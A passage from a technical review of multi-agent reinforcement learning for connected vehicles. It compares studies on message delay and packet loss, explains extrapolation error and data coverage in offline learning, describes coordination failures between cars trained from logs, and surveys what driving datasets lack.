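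The results also don't get steadily worse as the delay grows. Policies trained for delays of one, two and five steps had 0, 2 and 1 collisions, and returns (total discounted reward) of 120, 125 and 162. Each delay had its own policy, so the rise in return is more likely due to luck in training than to older information making cars drive better. Differences of one or two collisions are too small to mean much. A policy trained with delays that varied between zero and five steps had no collisions and a return of 140.

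The team then tested the policies on one-tenth-scale cars without further training. The delay-aware policies had no collisions on either of two tracks with zero, one or two obstacles. The older shielded policy had 0, 1 and 2 collisions as the number of obstacles rose. With messages switched off, the cars had 0, 1 and 1 collisions and took 7 to 14% longer to finish than the best delay-aware cars with the same controller.

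Using late messages without allowing for the delay was therefore no safer than using no messages, which fits what Yuan and colleagues found in their game. But the collision counts are very small, and Smith and colleagues don't say how many trials each one covers. Each method also had the same counts on both tracks, which is odd if the runs were independent.

The small cars' latency was 10 to 20 ms, well below their 100 ms decision step. But they exchanged only five messages a second, so they still drove on data up to about two steps old. If a simulator step also lasts 100 ms, the tests with these cars didn't cover the delays of three to five steps included in training.

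Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between policies in a platoon. They used a fixed delay of 0.5 seconds, or five decision steps, to cover communication, sensors and the car's response. They compared their delay-aware method with three existing MARL methods, ConseNet, MADDPG and NeurComm, over 50 trials in each of two situations.

In the easier scenario, where the leader starts with a large gap to close, the delay-aware method and ConseNet had no collisions, MADDPG had 27 and NeurComm had 50. In the harder scenario, where the whole platoon starts too fast and has to slow to 15 m/s, the delay-aware method had 3 collisions, ConseNet had 12, and MADDPG and NeurComm had 50 each.

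These numbers probably overstate the harm from delay. Liu and colleagues report that MADDPG and NeurComm had trouble learning the catch-up task at all, and the experiments included no run without delay, so they don't show whether either method could have driven safely without it. ConseNet is the fairer comparison. In the catch-up task, it earned slightly more reward than the delay-aware method with five or eight cars and fell far behind only with ten.

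The delay-aware method also used an action filter. At each step, the filter computes an acceleration from a standard car-following formula and uses it instead of the policy's choice if the reward would be at least as high. The experiment doesn't separate the filter's contribution from that of the delay-aware training. The simulated cars also couldn't brake harder than 2 m/s², a quarter of the braking assumed in the crossing example, so they were less able than real cars to recover from a late reaction.

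### A junction where delay mostly costs time

Fan and colleagues measure the effect of delay better, because they compare a policy with itself. They took the trained policy for the junction without traffic lights and either delayed the records of other vehicles by 30 to 180 ms or dropped 10 to 50% of them. They paired each of these runs with one that had the same random traffic but in which every record arrived without delay, so the difference between the two runs comes mostly from the communication.

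Travel time changed the most, rising by about one to two standard deviations. Completion and collision rates stayed close to those of the paired runs. Delay and packet loss had similar effects. This makes sense because, if a car sends a record every 100 ms and half are lost at random, the newest record is on average only 100 ms older than it would otherwise be. Long gaps are rare when losses are random, with a 3% chance of losing five records in a row. Clustered losses on a real road could do more harm.

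Fan and colleagues then delayed or dropped the cars' Stop and Go intentions, while keeping a slight delay in the vehicle records. Delays of up to 180 ms changed each of the three measures by at most about a third of a standard deviation, and dropping up to half of the intentions had little effect on collisions or travel time.

These results rule out a large increase in collisions but not a small one. The paper reports each change as

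$$z=\frac{\overline{\Delta m}}{\sigma_m^{0}},$$

where $\overline{\Delta m}$ is the average change between paired runs and $\sigma_m^{0}$ is how much the measure varied from run to run without the impairment. If the four or so crashed vehicles in the main test were in two crashes of two vehicles each, in different runs, the standard deviation of the collision rate is about 0.46 percentage points. A rise from 0.10% to 0.21% would then be only a quarter of a standard deviation and would look like nothing on the paper's charts, even though collisions had doubled. A rise to 1% would be about two standard deviations and easy to see.

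Although a 180 ms delay was enough to make both cars go in the crossing example, the policy handled delay well, partly because each car updates its decision every 100 ms. These updates can correct an error that comes and goes, but not one that persists.

Exchanging intentions handles that case because it lets the priority rule in each car, which Fan and colleagues call local arbitration, settle competing requests. Removing the exchange made collisions much more common, but delaying it did little harm. An intention that is 180 ms old is still correct unless the sender has changed its plan since.

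Delayed data is also unlikely to change the arbitration rule's decisions. Waiting time makes up 40% of a car's priority score, traffic on its approach 30%, and the comparison with conflicting approaches 20%. Distance to the stop line, which delay distorts most, makes up only 10%. Waiting times and queues hardly change in 180 ms. If the score scales distance to the 55-metre approach, a position error of 2.5 metres changes the score by less than half a percent of its range. Two cars would therefore compute different crossing orders only if their scores were almost equal.

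The cars were also slow. The average crossing took 35 seconds, so most cars must have spent much of that time queuing or crawling. A delayed position report is still correct if the car hasn't moved since. Fan and colleagues didn't repeat the delay tests in light traffic, where cars arrive faster and an outdated position is more misleading.

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) extends the exchange of intentions. Each car predicts what it will observe over the next two steps, estimates how likely it would be to choose each action, and sends those probabilities to other cars. This could make communication more tolerant of delay, because a forecast for two steps ahead still covers a future step if it arrives one step late. But the forecast depends on predicting what the other cars will do, so it could be wrong even when it arrives on time.

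### When the traffic changes faster than the forecast

Fan and colleagues also tested the same policy with different numbers of lanes, amounts of traffic, shares of CAVs and mixes of human drivers, without changing the communication settings. In all of these tests, every vehicle got through and the collision rate stayed below 0.36%.

The next test combined heavy traffic, 70% aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres. Every 12 to 22 seconds, one human-driven car did something unexpected, such as accelerating hard, making an emergency stop, forcing a lane change, or setting off and then braking. All the vehicles still got through, in about the same time as in ordinary heavy traffic, but the collision rate rose from 0.10% to 8.42%, or about one vehicle in twelve.

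Extra delay didn't cause these collisions, but the problem is related. A car entering the junction relies on a forecast of what the others will do while it crosses, and a sudden manoeuvre makes that forecast wrong. If a human driver accelerates at 3 m/s², a forecast that assumed constant speed is off by only 5 centimetres after 180 ms, but 1.5 metres after a second. The policy predicts what human drivers will do, but its predictor failed to identify a third of the aggressive drivers and missed about one in nine cases where a human-driven car entered the junction within the next second.

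Erratic drivers were a much greater danger for this policy than delays of up to 180 ms. Fan and colleagues tested the two separately, so their combined effect is unclear. Delay could matter more among erratic drivers than in the calmer traffic where they measured it, because a late message about a sudden manoeuvre leaves less time to react.

### Lost messages and cautious policies

Two experiments on lost messages also found that cars slowed down. In Fan and Chung's motorway-merging study, five CAVs shared the road with human-driven cars that could also send messages. Losing 40% of messages noticeably worsened average speed and completion time, but changed the collision rate less.

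This result is surprisingly mild, given that the policy cannot distinguish a lost message from an empty road. Fan and Chung attribute it to the reward, which deducts 200 points for a collision and 100 for running out of time, but only 1 for each extra time step. This gives the policy a strong incentive to slow down under uncertainty.

Tests of other rewards support this explanation. When each car was rewarded only for its own progress and safety, the cars were fastest but collided more. When they shared a reward for the whole group's performance, they drove more cautiously and collided less. The same loss of information could therefore cause more collisions under one reward and longer journeys under another.

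Fan and Chung also found that, with a loss rate of 20%, performance fell only a little when only the cars missed messages. Speed and safety fell much more when the central critic also missed data about the vehicles during training. Every car learns from the critic's estimates, so errors in its data affect them all. This is a reason to train the critic on complete data, even if the cars will never have it on the road.

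Cai and Bouroche's *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs* studied five automated cars following an unpredictable human driver on a straight road. When a packet was lost, their policy kept using the last valid record. As the loss rate rose from 10% to 50%, their congestion index rose from 1.25 to 1.45 (above 2 means heavy congestion). With a simpler policy, the index rose from 1.39 to 1.68.

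This is evidence that traffic can keep moving when many messages are lost, but Cai and Bouroche didn't report collisions. They also assumed that messages arrive with negligible delay, so their results don't apply to a link where every message is late.

### Planned paths and actual driving

The longest delays in these experiments had the smallest reported effect. In *Defer to Plan*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that combines a car's lidar data with data from a roadside unit and outputs a path for the car. The system combines the two sources when it plans the path, rather than when it detects objects as earlier systems do, so it can give the roadside data more weight at a blocked junction than on an open road.

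Li and colleagues made the roadside data 200, 400 or 600 ms late and measured the average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planned positions and those on a reference path:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\right\rVert .$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the reference position, and $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. With a 600 ms delay, their system's error rose from 0.599 to 0.613 metres (2.3%), while the error of CoDriving, an older system, rose from 0.618 to 0.635 metres (2.8%).

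The 14-millimetre increase is an average, so it can hide a few serious errors. Roadside data matter most in rare situations, such as when a van hides a cyclist. If the delay changed the plan in only one scene out of a hundred, and made it 1.4 metres worse there, the average error would rise by the same 14 millimetres. Displacement error also doesn't distinguish a plan that stops a metre too early from one that stops a metre too late, though only the second may hit the cyclist.

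The paper's driving results show that this error is a poor predictor of safety. Li and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next, on 67 simulated routes with hazards such as hidden pedestrians. These tests did not include the added delay.

| System | Average path error | Routes completed | Infraction score (higher is better) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
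| V2X-ViT | 0.629 m | 91.98% | 0.42 | 39.35 |
| CoopDet3D | 0.623 m | 88.12% | 0.71 | 63.04 |
| CoDriving | 0.619 m | 92.34% | 0.82 | 77.15 |
| *Defer to Plan* | 0.598 m | 91.05% | 0.88 | 79.72 |

V2X-ViT and CoDriving differ by 1 centimetre in path error and complete almost the same share of their routes, but V2X-ViT's driving score is about half of CoDriving's because it commits far more infractions. The 600 ms delay increased CoDriving's path error by 1.7 centimetres, which is more than the gap between the two systems. A small change in path error therefore can't show that a system is still safe, though this doesn't mean that the delay would halve CoDriving's driving score.

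The effect may also be small simply because the delay applied only to the roadside data, while the car's own lidar stayed up to date. A car's path usually depends on the road, its destination and vehicles it can detect itself. Losses are larger in tests that score shared perception directly, such as the drop of more than a quarter that Yang and colleagues measured at a delay of 893 ms. Both results could be true of the same car, since failing to detect a vehicle changes the planned path only if that vehicle is in the way.

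### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in what they delayed, what they measured, and whether they included a perfect link for comparison.

| Study | Task | Messages | Perfect link for comparison? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Highway | 1 to 5 steps late | No | At two steps, 2 collisions with delay in training and 15 without |
| Liu and colleagues | Platoon | 0.5 s late, including sensors and vehicle response | No | 3 collisions when slowing down, compared with 12 to 50 for other methods |
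| Fan and colleagues | Junction | Up to 180 ms late or 50% lost | Yes | Longer journeys, little change in collisions |
| Fan and Chung | Merging | 20% or 40% lost | Yes | Slower traffic, smaller change in collisions |
| Cai and Bouroche | Car following | 10 to 50% lost | No | More congestion, collisions not reported |
| Li and colleagues | City driving | Up to 600 ms late | Yes | Path error up 2 to 3% |

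The most alarming results compare different policies at the same delay, while the most reassuring ones compare the same method with and without the impairment. Smith and colleagues' results would also look reassuring if they covered only the delay-aware policy, which had 0, 2 and 1 collisions as the delay grew from one step to five, much like what Fan and colleagues found at the junction. Both teams designed their systems for late data and gave them a separate check on dangerous actions. The 15 collisions came from a policy that made no allowance for delay.

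There is fairly good evidence that a system built for late messages can tolerate a delay of about two decision steps, at least in simulation. The evidence that delay is dangerous for systems not built for it is weaker than it looks from the raw numbers, because neither the highway experiment nor the platoon experiment shows how those systems drive when messages arrive without delay. Delay is probably still dangerous for them, since it would be surprising if policies trained on perfect information never made the mistake in the crossing example.

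Speed accounts for some of the remaining difference. At 30 m/s, the platoon's top speed, a car travels 15 metres during the 0.5-second delay, while a car approaching a junction at 2 m/s travels 36 centimetres in 180 ms. The distance a car travels during the delay, relative to the gap it has to keep, is therefore a better basis for comparing these experiments than the delay in milliseconds.

The effect of delay also depends on how much the car needs the messages. If its own sensors already cover most of what matters, late messages can do little harm, as long as the policy doesn't give them priority over its sensors. In Smith and colleagues' simulation, messages from other cars reduced the share of actions that the shield had to correct from 18.7% to 11.4%. This is a useful improvement, but it also means the cars could handle most situations without messages. In Fan and colleagues' junction,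 cars get all their information about other vehicles by radio, so a bad link can do them much more harm. That makes their low collision rate more impressive, but it depends on cars being able to wait for the next message, as they can at a stop line. A car in a fast platoon or at the end of a slip road has to act on the information it has.

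## Why can a policy learned from narrow logs fail when vehicles must coordinate?

Most of the policies in the delay experiments were trained in simulators, where they could learn from their own crashes. A policy trained only on records never gets this correction, so it can overrate actions that no recorded driver took. Coordination adds another problem, because cars that each copy common behaviour from the records can still do something together that no recorded group did, such as entering a crossing at the same moment.

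### One car and an action nobody took

Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For each record $(s,a,s',r)$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\left(s',\pi(s')\right).$$

The record contains the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, but the new policy chooses the next action $\pi(s')$. If no recorded driver took that action in that state, its estimated value is an extrapolation.

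Suppose every recorded driver yielded when the gap in the crossing traffic was under two seconds, and a car now faces a gap of 1.5 seconds. The learned value of yielding is 5, which many records support. No record shows a car going at such a short gap, so the network extrapolates from longer gaps, where going saved time, and estimates the value of going at 8. The true value is −100, because the car would crash. The policy chooses to go because 8 is higher than 5. Training then uses the 8 to compute the target for the previous step, which becomes 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 instead of the 4.95 that yielding would give. The network therefore learns to overestimate the value of approaching a short gap, and the error keeps spreading to earlier steps.

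The estimates don't have to be too high on average for this to happen, because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. If the estimates for ten actions have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the largest error is still about 1.5 standard deviations above zero on average. A policy learning online would try the overrated action, get a bad result and lower the estimate, but a policy learning offline can't try the action and has no data that contradicts the estimate.

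Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. Missing data is the most obvious cause, but they also attribute it to having too few samples of random outcomes and to training that concentrates on situations common in the logs but rare under the new policy.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" tested a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated robot that learns to hop. In one test, two copies of the algorithm trained on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another test, the algorithm learned from a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon chose actions that the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

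Records of good driving, like the expert's records, contain very little evidence about which actions are dangerous, because careful drivers rarely crash.

### Measuring coverage

The concentrability coefficient measures how well a set of records covers a policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a version that concerns only the best policy, $\pi^*$:

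$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is roughly the share of time the best policy would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the records with that state and action.

Suppose the best policy would spend 10% of its steps entering three-second gaps, but only 1% of the records show this. The ratio for those steps is 10. The rest of its driving makes up 90% of its steps and 99% of the records, a ratio of about 0.9. The coefficient is the larger ratio, 10. It would be 1 if the records came from the best policy itself, and infinite if they left out anything that the best policy does.

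For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a suitably cautious algorithm falls short of the best action by at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. If coverage is ten times worse ($C^*$ is ten times larger), the same guarantee requires ten times as many records. For a sequence of decisions, the bound also grows with the number of states and very steeply with the planning horizon. At a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 would take about ten billion times $C^*$ records per state. These bounds are useful for understanding how data needs scale, but engineers can't use them to determine how many hours of driving to record.

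Full coverage is a much stronger requirement, because the ratio must stay bounded for every possible policy, including policies that cause crashes. No one should collect such data on a public road. Coverage of one good policy is far more realistic, but it is enough only if the algorithm is conservative about actions with few records.

One way to do this is to subtract from each action's average reward a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows. Suppose going has an average reward of 0.9 over 4 records, and yielding has 0.7 over 400. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, going scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and yielding scores 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the policy yields. This is called pessimism, and most offline algorithms now use some form of it.

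### Two cars that each copy the records well

Now suppose that two cars meet at a crossing, and the records contain only two outcomes. In half of them A goes and B yields, and in the other half A yields and B goes. An engineer trains one policy to imitate A and another to imitate B. Each imitator learns to go half the time. If they choose independently, the results are:

| Joint action | Share of records | Share with two imitators |
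|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 50% | 25% |
| A yields, B goes | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both yield | 0% | 25% |

Suppose that in every logged encounter between two cars, one goes and the other yields, and each car goes half the time. If each car learns these odds but chooses independently, both go in a quarter of encounters, although this never happens in the logs. If they choose again whenever both yield, a third of encounters end with both going.

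Checking each car separately would not reveal the problem. Car A goes in 50% of the records and in 50% of its own decisions, so the ratio of the second frequency to the first is 1, and the same is true of car B. But the joint action (Go, Go) is out of distribution. The cars choose it 25% of the time and it never appears in the records, so its ratio is infinite.

The records contain enough information to solve this problem. A joint policy in which A always goes and B always yields has a coefficient of only 2, because A goes and B yields in half of the records. The engineer loses this information by splitting the records to learn a separate policy for each car.

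The example also assumes that nothing in the two cars' inputs indicates which should go first. If the nearer car always went first in the records, and each imitator had both distances as input, they could learn that rule and never conflict. The risk of conflict is greatest when the recorded drivers decided who went first using a signal the policy doesn't receive, such as a wave of the hand.

*Cooperative Policy Agreement* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the same structure in a game where two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Agents that learned offline chose the same action half the time, even when the data contained all four joint actions with their rewards.

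### How the problem grows

With $n$ vehicles and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each, every state has $|\mathcal{A}|^n$ joint actions. Two merging cars with five actions each have 25, and ten cars have nearly 10 million. Any real set of logs contains only a tiny fraction of these.

Most of the missing combinations don't matter, since cars at opposite ends of a road hardly affect each other. But failures add up as more cars interact. If ten cars meet in five separate pairs like A and B, independent imitators get all five pairs right only 3% of the time, and 76% of the time both cars go in at least one pair.

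The same growth undermines value estimates. Jin and Montana (2025) point out in *Partial Action Replacement* that the usual training target evaluates a joint action in which every agent follows its new policy at once, and that combination is almost certain to be missing from the data. Extrapolation error, which a single car risks when it tries something new, is therefore normal for a group.

### Learning from a partner who no longer exists

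Many multi-agent algorithms train each agent against its partners' recorded actions. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek et al., 2024) calls this "best response under data". It keeps training tied to real data, but each agent adapts to its partners' past behavior while those partners are also changing.

A policy learned from narrow logs can fail even if every value estimate is correct. Suppose two vehicles, A and B, meet at a crossing. The outcome is worth 1 if one goes and the other yields, 0 if both yield and −10 if both go. In the logs, each vehicle goes half the time. Against that behavior, A would average −4.5 by going and 0.5 by yielding, so it learns always to yield. B learns the same thing from the same calculation, so they never collide but also never cross. In a simulator, B would soon learn that A now always yields and that going has the higher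 value.

Tilbury and colleagues analyse games simple enough to solve exactly. In one, two agents each choose a number and both receive the product, so they do well if their signs match. The gradient that trains each agent is its partner's average action in the data. The team sampled actions evenly from the whole range, and by chance the averages were −0.02 for one agent and 0.04 for the other. Though tiny, these averages had opposite signs, so training pushed the agents in opposite directions, towards low rewards, from all three starting points tested.

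A second game has two equally good solutions, where both agents choose about 0.61 or both choose about −0.61. Suppose the data are centred on the positive solution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. By the paper's formula, both agents learn to choose about 0.61 if $\sigma$ is 0, 0.44 if it is 0.5 and 0.24 if it is 1. Their reward falls from 0.56 to 0.43 and then to 0.15. More varied data makes the result worse because each agent hedges against partner behaviour that it will never encounter.

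Agents that coordinate have to agree on one of several good strategies and then fine-tune their actions to fit each other. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) named the difficulty of learning this from fixed data the offline coordination problem, and found that existing methods failed at it even in simple environments. In *CODA*, Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) argue that both agreeing and fine-tuning depend on agents adapting to one another during training, which fixed data can't provide however well it covers the possible actions. Giving the critic every agent's observations and actions doesn't restore this adaptation.

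### The coverage that several decision-makers need

Theory confirms that covering one good outcome may not be enough when there are several decision-makers. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, consider two players with opposite interests. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In their example, the first player picks a row and wants a high number, while the second picks a column and wants a low one:

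| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | not in the data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the missing number is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The data contain both pairs, but no algorithm can tell which is the equilibrium, even with unlimited records of the other three cells.

Cui and Du prove that the data must cover every case in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything, a condition they call unilateral concentration. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) contrasts this with the single-agent case, where covering the best policy is enough. The condition is a worst case, and *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that some games need considerably less.

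According to *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), the requirement grows with the sum of the players' action counts, while full coverage grows with their product. For ten cars with five actions each, that is 50 compared with nearly 10 million. The paper also points out that the requirement is circular, since one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it.

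These proofs apply only partly to cooperating cars. If the cars share one reward and learn a single joint policy, they are mathematically one decision-maker, so the logs need to cover only one good joint policy, as in the go/yield example. The stronger condition matters more when cars have their own goals, as human drivers and rival manufacturers' cars do. The logs would then need cases where one car breaks the expected pattern while the others keep to it, such as by going when it should yield. Many of these cases are near misses, which careful drivers seldom produce.

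### Staying close to the recorded drivers

The most direct remedy for extrapolation error is to restrict the policy to actions like those in the records. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), does this as follows:

1. Train a generative model to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones for a given state.
2. In each state, draw several candidate actions from this model and let another network adjust them slightly.
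3. Choose the candidate with the highest estimated value.
4. When updating the values, train two estimates and favour the lower one, so that unfamiliar states look less attractive.

At the 1.5-second gap, the generative model would almost never propose Go, so Go's false value of 8 would do no harm. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a predictable world with finitely many states, a simplified version of the method does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any state in the data.

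Other algorithms allow any action but charge for departing from the records. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_i(o_i,a_i)\right]-\lambda\,D(\pi_i,\mu_i),$$

where $D$ measures how far car $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ is from its recorded behaviour $\mu_i$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the car copies the recorded drivers' faults, and if it is too small, the car exploits errors in $Q_i$.

Neither method prevents the collision at the crossing if each car applies it separately. Going and yielding are familiar actions for both A and B, so choosing each half the time carries no penalty. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (Lee, Xu and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that $\lambda$ limits each agent's drift but not the combined effect on the group.

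### Conservative value estimates

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the value estimates instead of restricting the actions. Each update minimises

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

The last term fits the usual target $y$. The first two lower the estimated value of actions the new policy would choose and raise that of actions the recorded drivers took. They cancel out if the new policy matches the drivers' policy. With a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the new policy is at most its true value, so training can't favour a policy because its value is overestimated.

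For several agents, *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the penalty to one agent at a time and holds the others to their recorded actions. In the logs, A always yielded when B went, so the algorithm lowers the value of the dangerous case where both go. But the cars may still fail to coordinate on which one goes, as they did when both had perfect values and waited forever.

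Jin and Montana apply a similar idea to the training target. Their algorithm replaces the recorded actions of one or more agents with actions from the new policies, keeps the rest, and gives less weight to combinations whose estimated values are uncertain. They prove that the mismatch with the data grows only linearly with the number of replaced agents if the recorded agents acted independently.

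Drivers at a crossing don't act independently. If A yielded because B was going, changing A's action to Go means both cars go, a combination the records lack. The guarantee therefore fails where coordination matters most, although it may hold well enough for cars that are far apart.

### Joint and sequential policies

A policy that chooses for both cars at once can simply learn the two recorded outcomes. The difficulty is making separate cars carry it out. Zhou and colleagues let the agents choose in order, each knowing the earlier choices:

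$$\pi(a_1,\ldots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\left(a_i\mid s,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1}\right).$$

At the crossing, A goes half the time. B then does the opposite of A, so the cars reproduce the records exactly and never both go.

This takes time because each car has to wait for the cars before it to choose. In a group of ten, the last car waits for nine messages. At 3 ms each over a direct radio, the wait is 27 ms, but if the cars transmit only five times a second, it could take up to 1.8 seconds.

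Zhou and colleagues avoid the wait by training a second set of policies to imitate the sequential one. Every car has the same list of good joint actions for each state and uses a shared random number to pick from it. The cars can agree on the number in advance or derive it from the current time. In effect, A and B see the same coin toss, and A goes if it comes up heads. The method requires every car to have compatible software and the same picture of the traffic. If the cars have different numbers, they choose independently again.

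A fixed convention, such as giving way to the car on the right, would also work. It is somewhat less flexible, but it is easy to check and doesn't need a random number.

Another approach is to generate the experience missing from the data. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* learns a simulator from the data in which agents can train together. Hedman and colleagues' CODA generates new joint trajectories that resemble the data but favour actions the current policies would take, so each agent trains with up-to-date partners. CODA solved both polynomial games taken from Tilbury and colleagues. On a harder task, controlling simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, it helped most when the data included expert behaviour. With medium or poor data, it did no better than generating trajectories without regard to the current policies,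 probably because the data contained little behaviour like that of the improved policies.

### When the records contain no safe joint behaviour

Pessimism helps a policy choose the best behaviour that the records support, but it can't supply behaviour that they lack. Suppose that in every recorded merge, the cars on the motorway held their speed and the joining car stopped at the end of the slip road. A pessimistic policy will also learn to stop there, because the records contain no evidence that opening a gap would be better, and pessimistic training lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) states that when the concentrability coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

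A pessimistic penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions whether or not they are dangerous. If the records contain no emergency braking, the penalty applies to braking hard as much as to accelerating into traffic. In an emergency, the policy may then choose a familiar action, such as gentle braking, that is no longer enough. In a situation unlike any in the records, every action is unfamiliar, so the penalty gives little guidance about which to choose.

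Knowledge missing from the logs has to come from another source, such as a simulator, new recordings or a hand-written rule. Steier recommends estimating the logs' coverage before deployment and withholding the policy if coverage is poor.

### What kind of data works best

Why such a policy fails depends on the algorithm. Jin and Montana compared the conservative method, which penalises one agent at a time, with their own version, which also replaces only one agent's action in each target. On a cooperative navigation task with expert data, the conservative method scored 112 and their version scored 97. With random data, their version scored 78 and the conservative method scored 62. A second task showed the same pattern. These results fit the theory, since random agents act independently and experts coordinate.

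Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the data while keeping the algorithms fixed, mostly on small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Data with a higher average score produced better policies. When they held the average score at 10 and varied the spread of scores, a moderate spread worked best. Too little variety leaves gaps in the data, and too much may cause the hedging that Tilbury and colleagues found.

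Formanek and colleagues compared two datasets with almost identical scores. Both had 4,992 episodes, a mean score of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36, and their histograms looked the same. Yet the same algorithm performed very differently on them. In one dataset, 83% of the combinations of state and joint action were distinct, compared with 10% in the other. The researchers also surveyed 13 earlier papers and found that most had generated their own data and only three had reported the spread of scores, so some claimed improvements in algorithms may be due to differences in data.

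The share of distinct combinations is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure coverage of good behaviour. In another StarCraft scenario, the good, medium and poor datasets scored 98%, 98% and 96%, although the average result in the good dataset was more than twice that in the poor one. The go/yield records would score close to zero because they repeat the same two outcomes, yet they contain everything a joint policy needs. For cars at a crossing, counting how often each pair of actions occurs in each type of conflict would be more informative.

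## What do driving logs leave out, and what has that cost in experiments?

Driving logs contain few dangerous moments, and hardly any show cars acting on each other's messages. In tests of a single car, changing the kind of driving in the training data raised the collision rate in hazardous scenes from 28% to 83%. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a group of connected cars. Two projects trained groups of cars on recorded data, one at a motorway on-ramp and one at a junction, but each used a single dataset, so they give only a rough idea of how much narrow data harms performance.

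### What a large dataset contains

nuScenes, a public dataset that many researchers use to train self-driving cars, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from the streets of Boston and Singapore. That is about 5.6 hours of driving. If a driver has a near-crash once every 100 hours, there is only about a 5% chance that 5.6 hours of that person's driving would contain one. All the scenes are urban, so they are little help in learning to merge onto a motorway.

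Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoIRL-AD*, describe much of nuScenes as easy and well covered, and their results suggest how much. They tested two single-car planners and found 124 moments at which at least one planned a path that would hit something. The paper's collision rates imply a test set of about 5,100 moments, so all the planned collisions came from roughly 2.4% of the test, and the two planners had identical safety records on the rest.

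The labels in nuScenes are also sparse in time, giving the positions of other road users only twice a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between labels. When two drivers reach a junction together, the labels may not show which of them slowed down first. A policy would need that information to learn how the drivers decided who would yield.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeoRL*, a general benchmark for offline learning, that safety usually rules out running an exploratory policy to gather more varied data. Researchers often use simulated records instead. According to *AD4RL* (2024), which adds real human driving to an offline benchmark, most earlier benchmark studies relied only on synthetic data from agents that were learning online. Such agents make many mistakes, so their records show what happens after a bad decision. Human logs show this much less often, so results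 from synthetic data may make offline learning look easier than it would be with real logs.

### Human drivers don't send V2V messages

The people in ordinary driving logs coordinate by watching each other, using their indicators and following the rules of the road. A policy can learn from this, for example, how large a gap people accept and who normally gives way. But the logs don't show how another CAV behaves after announcing Go, what it does when an expected message fails to arrive, or how it reacts to an out-of-date position. Even when a log contains the right joint action, the drivers chose it using different information from what the CAVs will have.

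Cooperative-driving datasets fill only part of this gap. Wu and colleagues compare their own dataset, CooperScene, with four others from real roads:

| Dataset | Equipped vehicles | Roadside units | Sequences | Radio measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X-C | 1 | 1 | 100 | No |
| V2V4Real | 2 | 0 | 41 | No |
| V2X-Seq | 1 | 1 | 95 | No |
| TUM-Traf | 1 | 1 | 30 | No |
| CooperScene | 3 | 1 | 24 | Yes |

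Three of the five datasets have only one equipped vehicle, so they contain no cooperation between cars. Another dataset, UrbanIng-V2X, covers several vehicles at several junctions, but Wu and colleagues know of no earlier real-world dataset that includes synchronised measurements of the C-V2X link.

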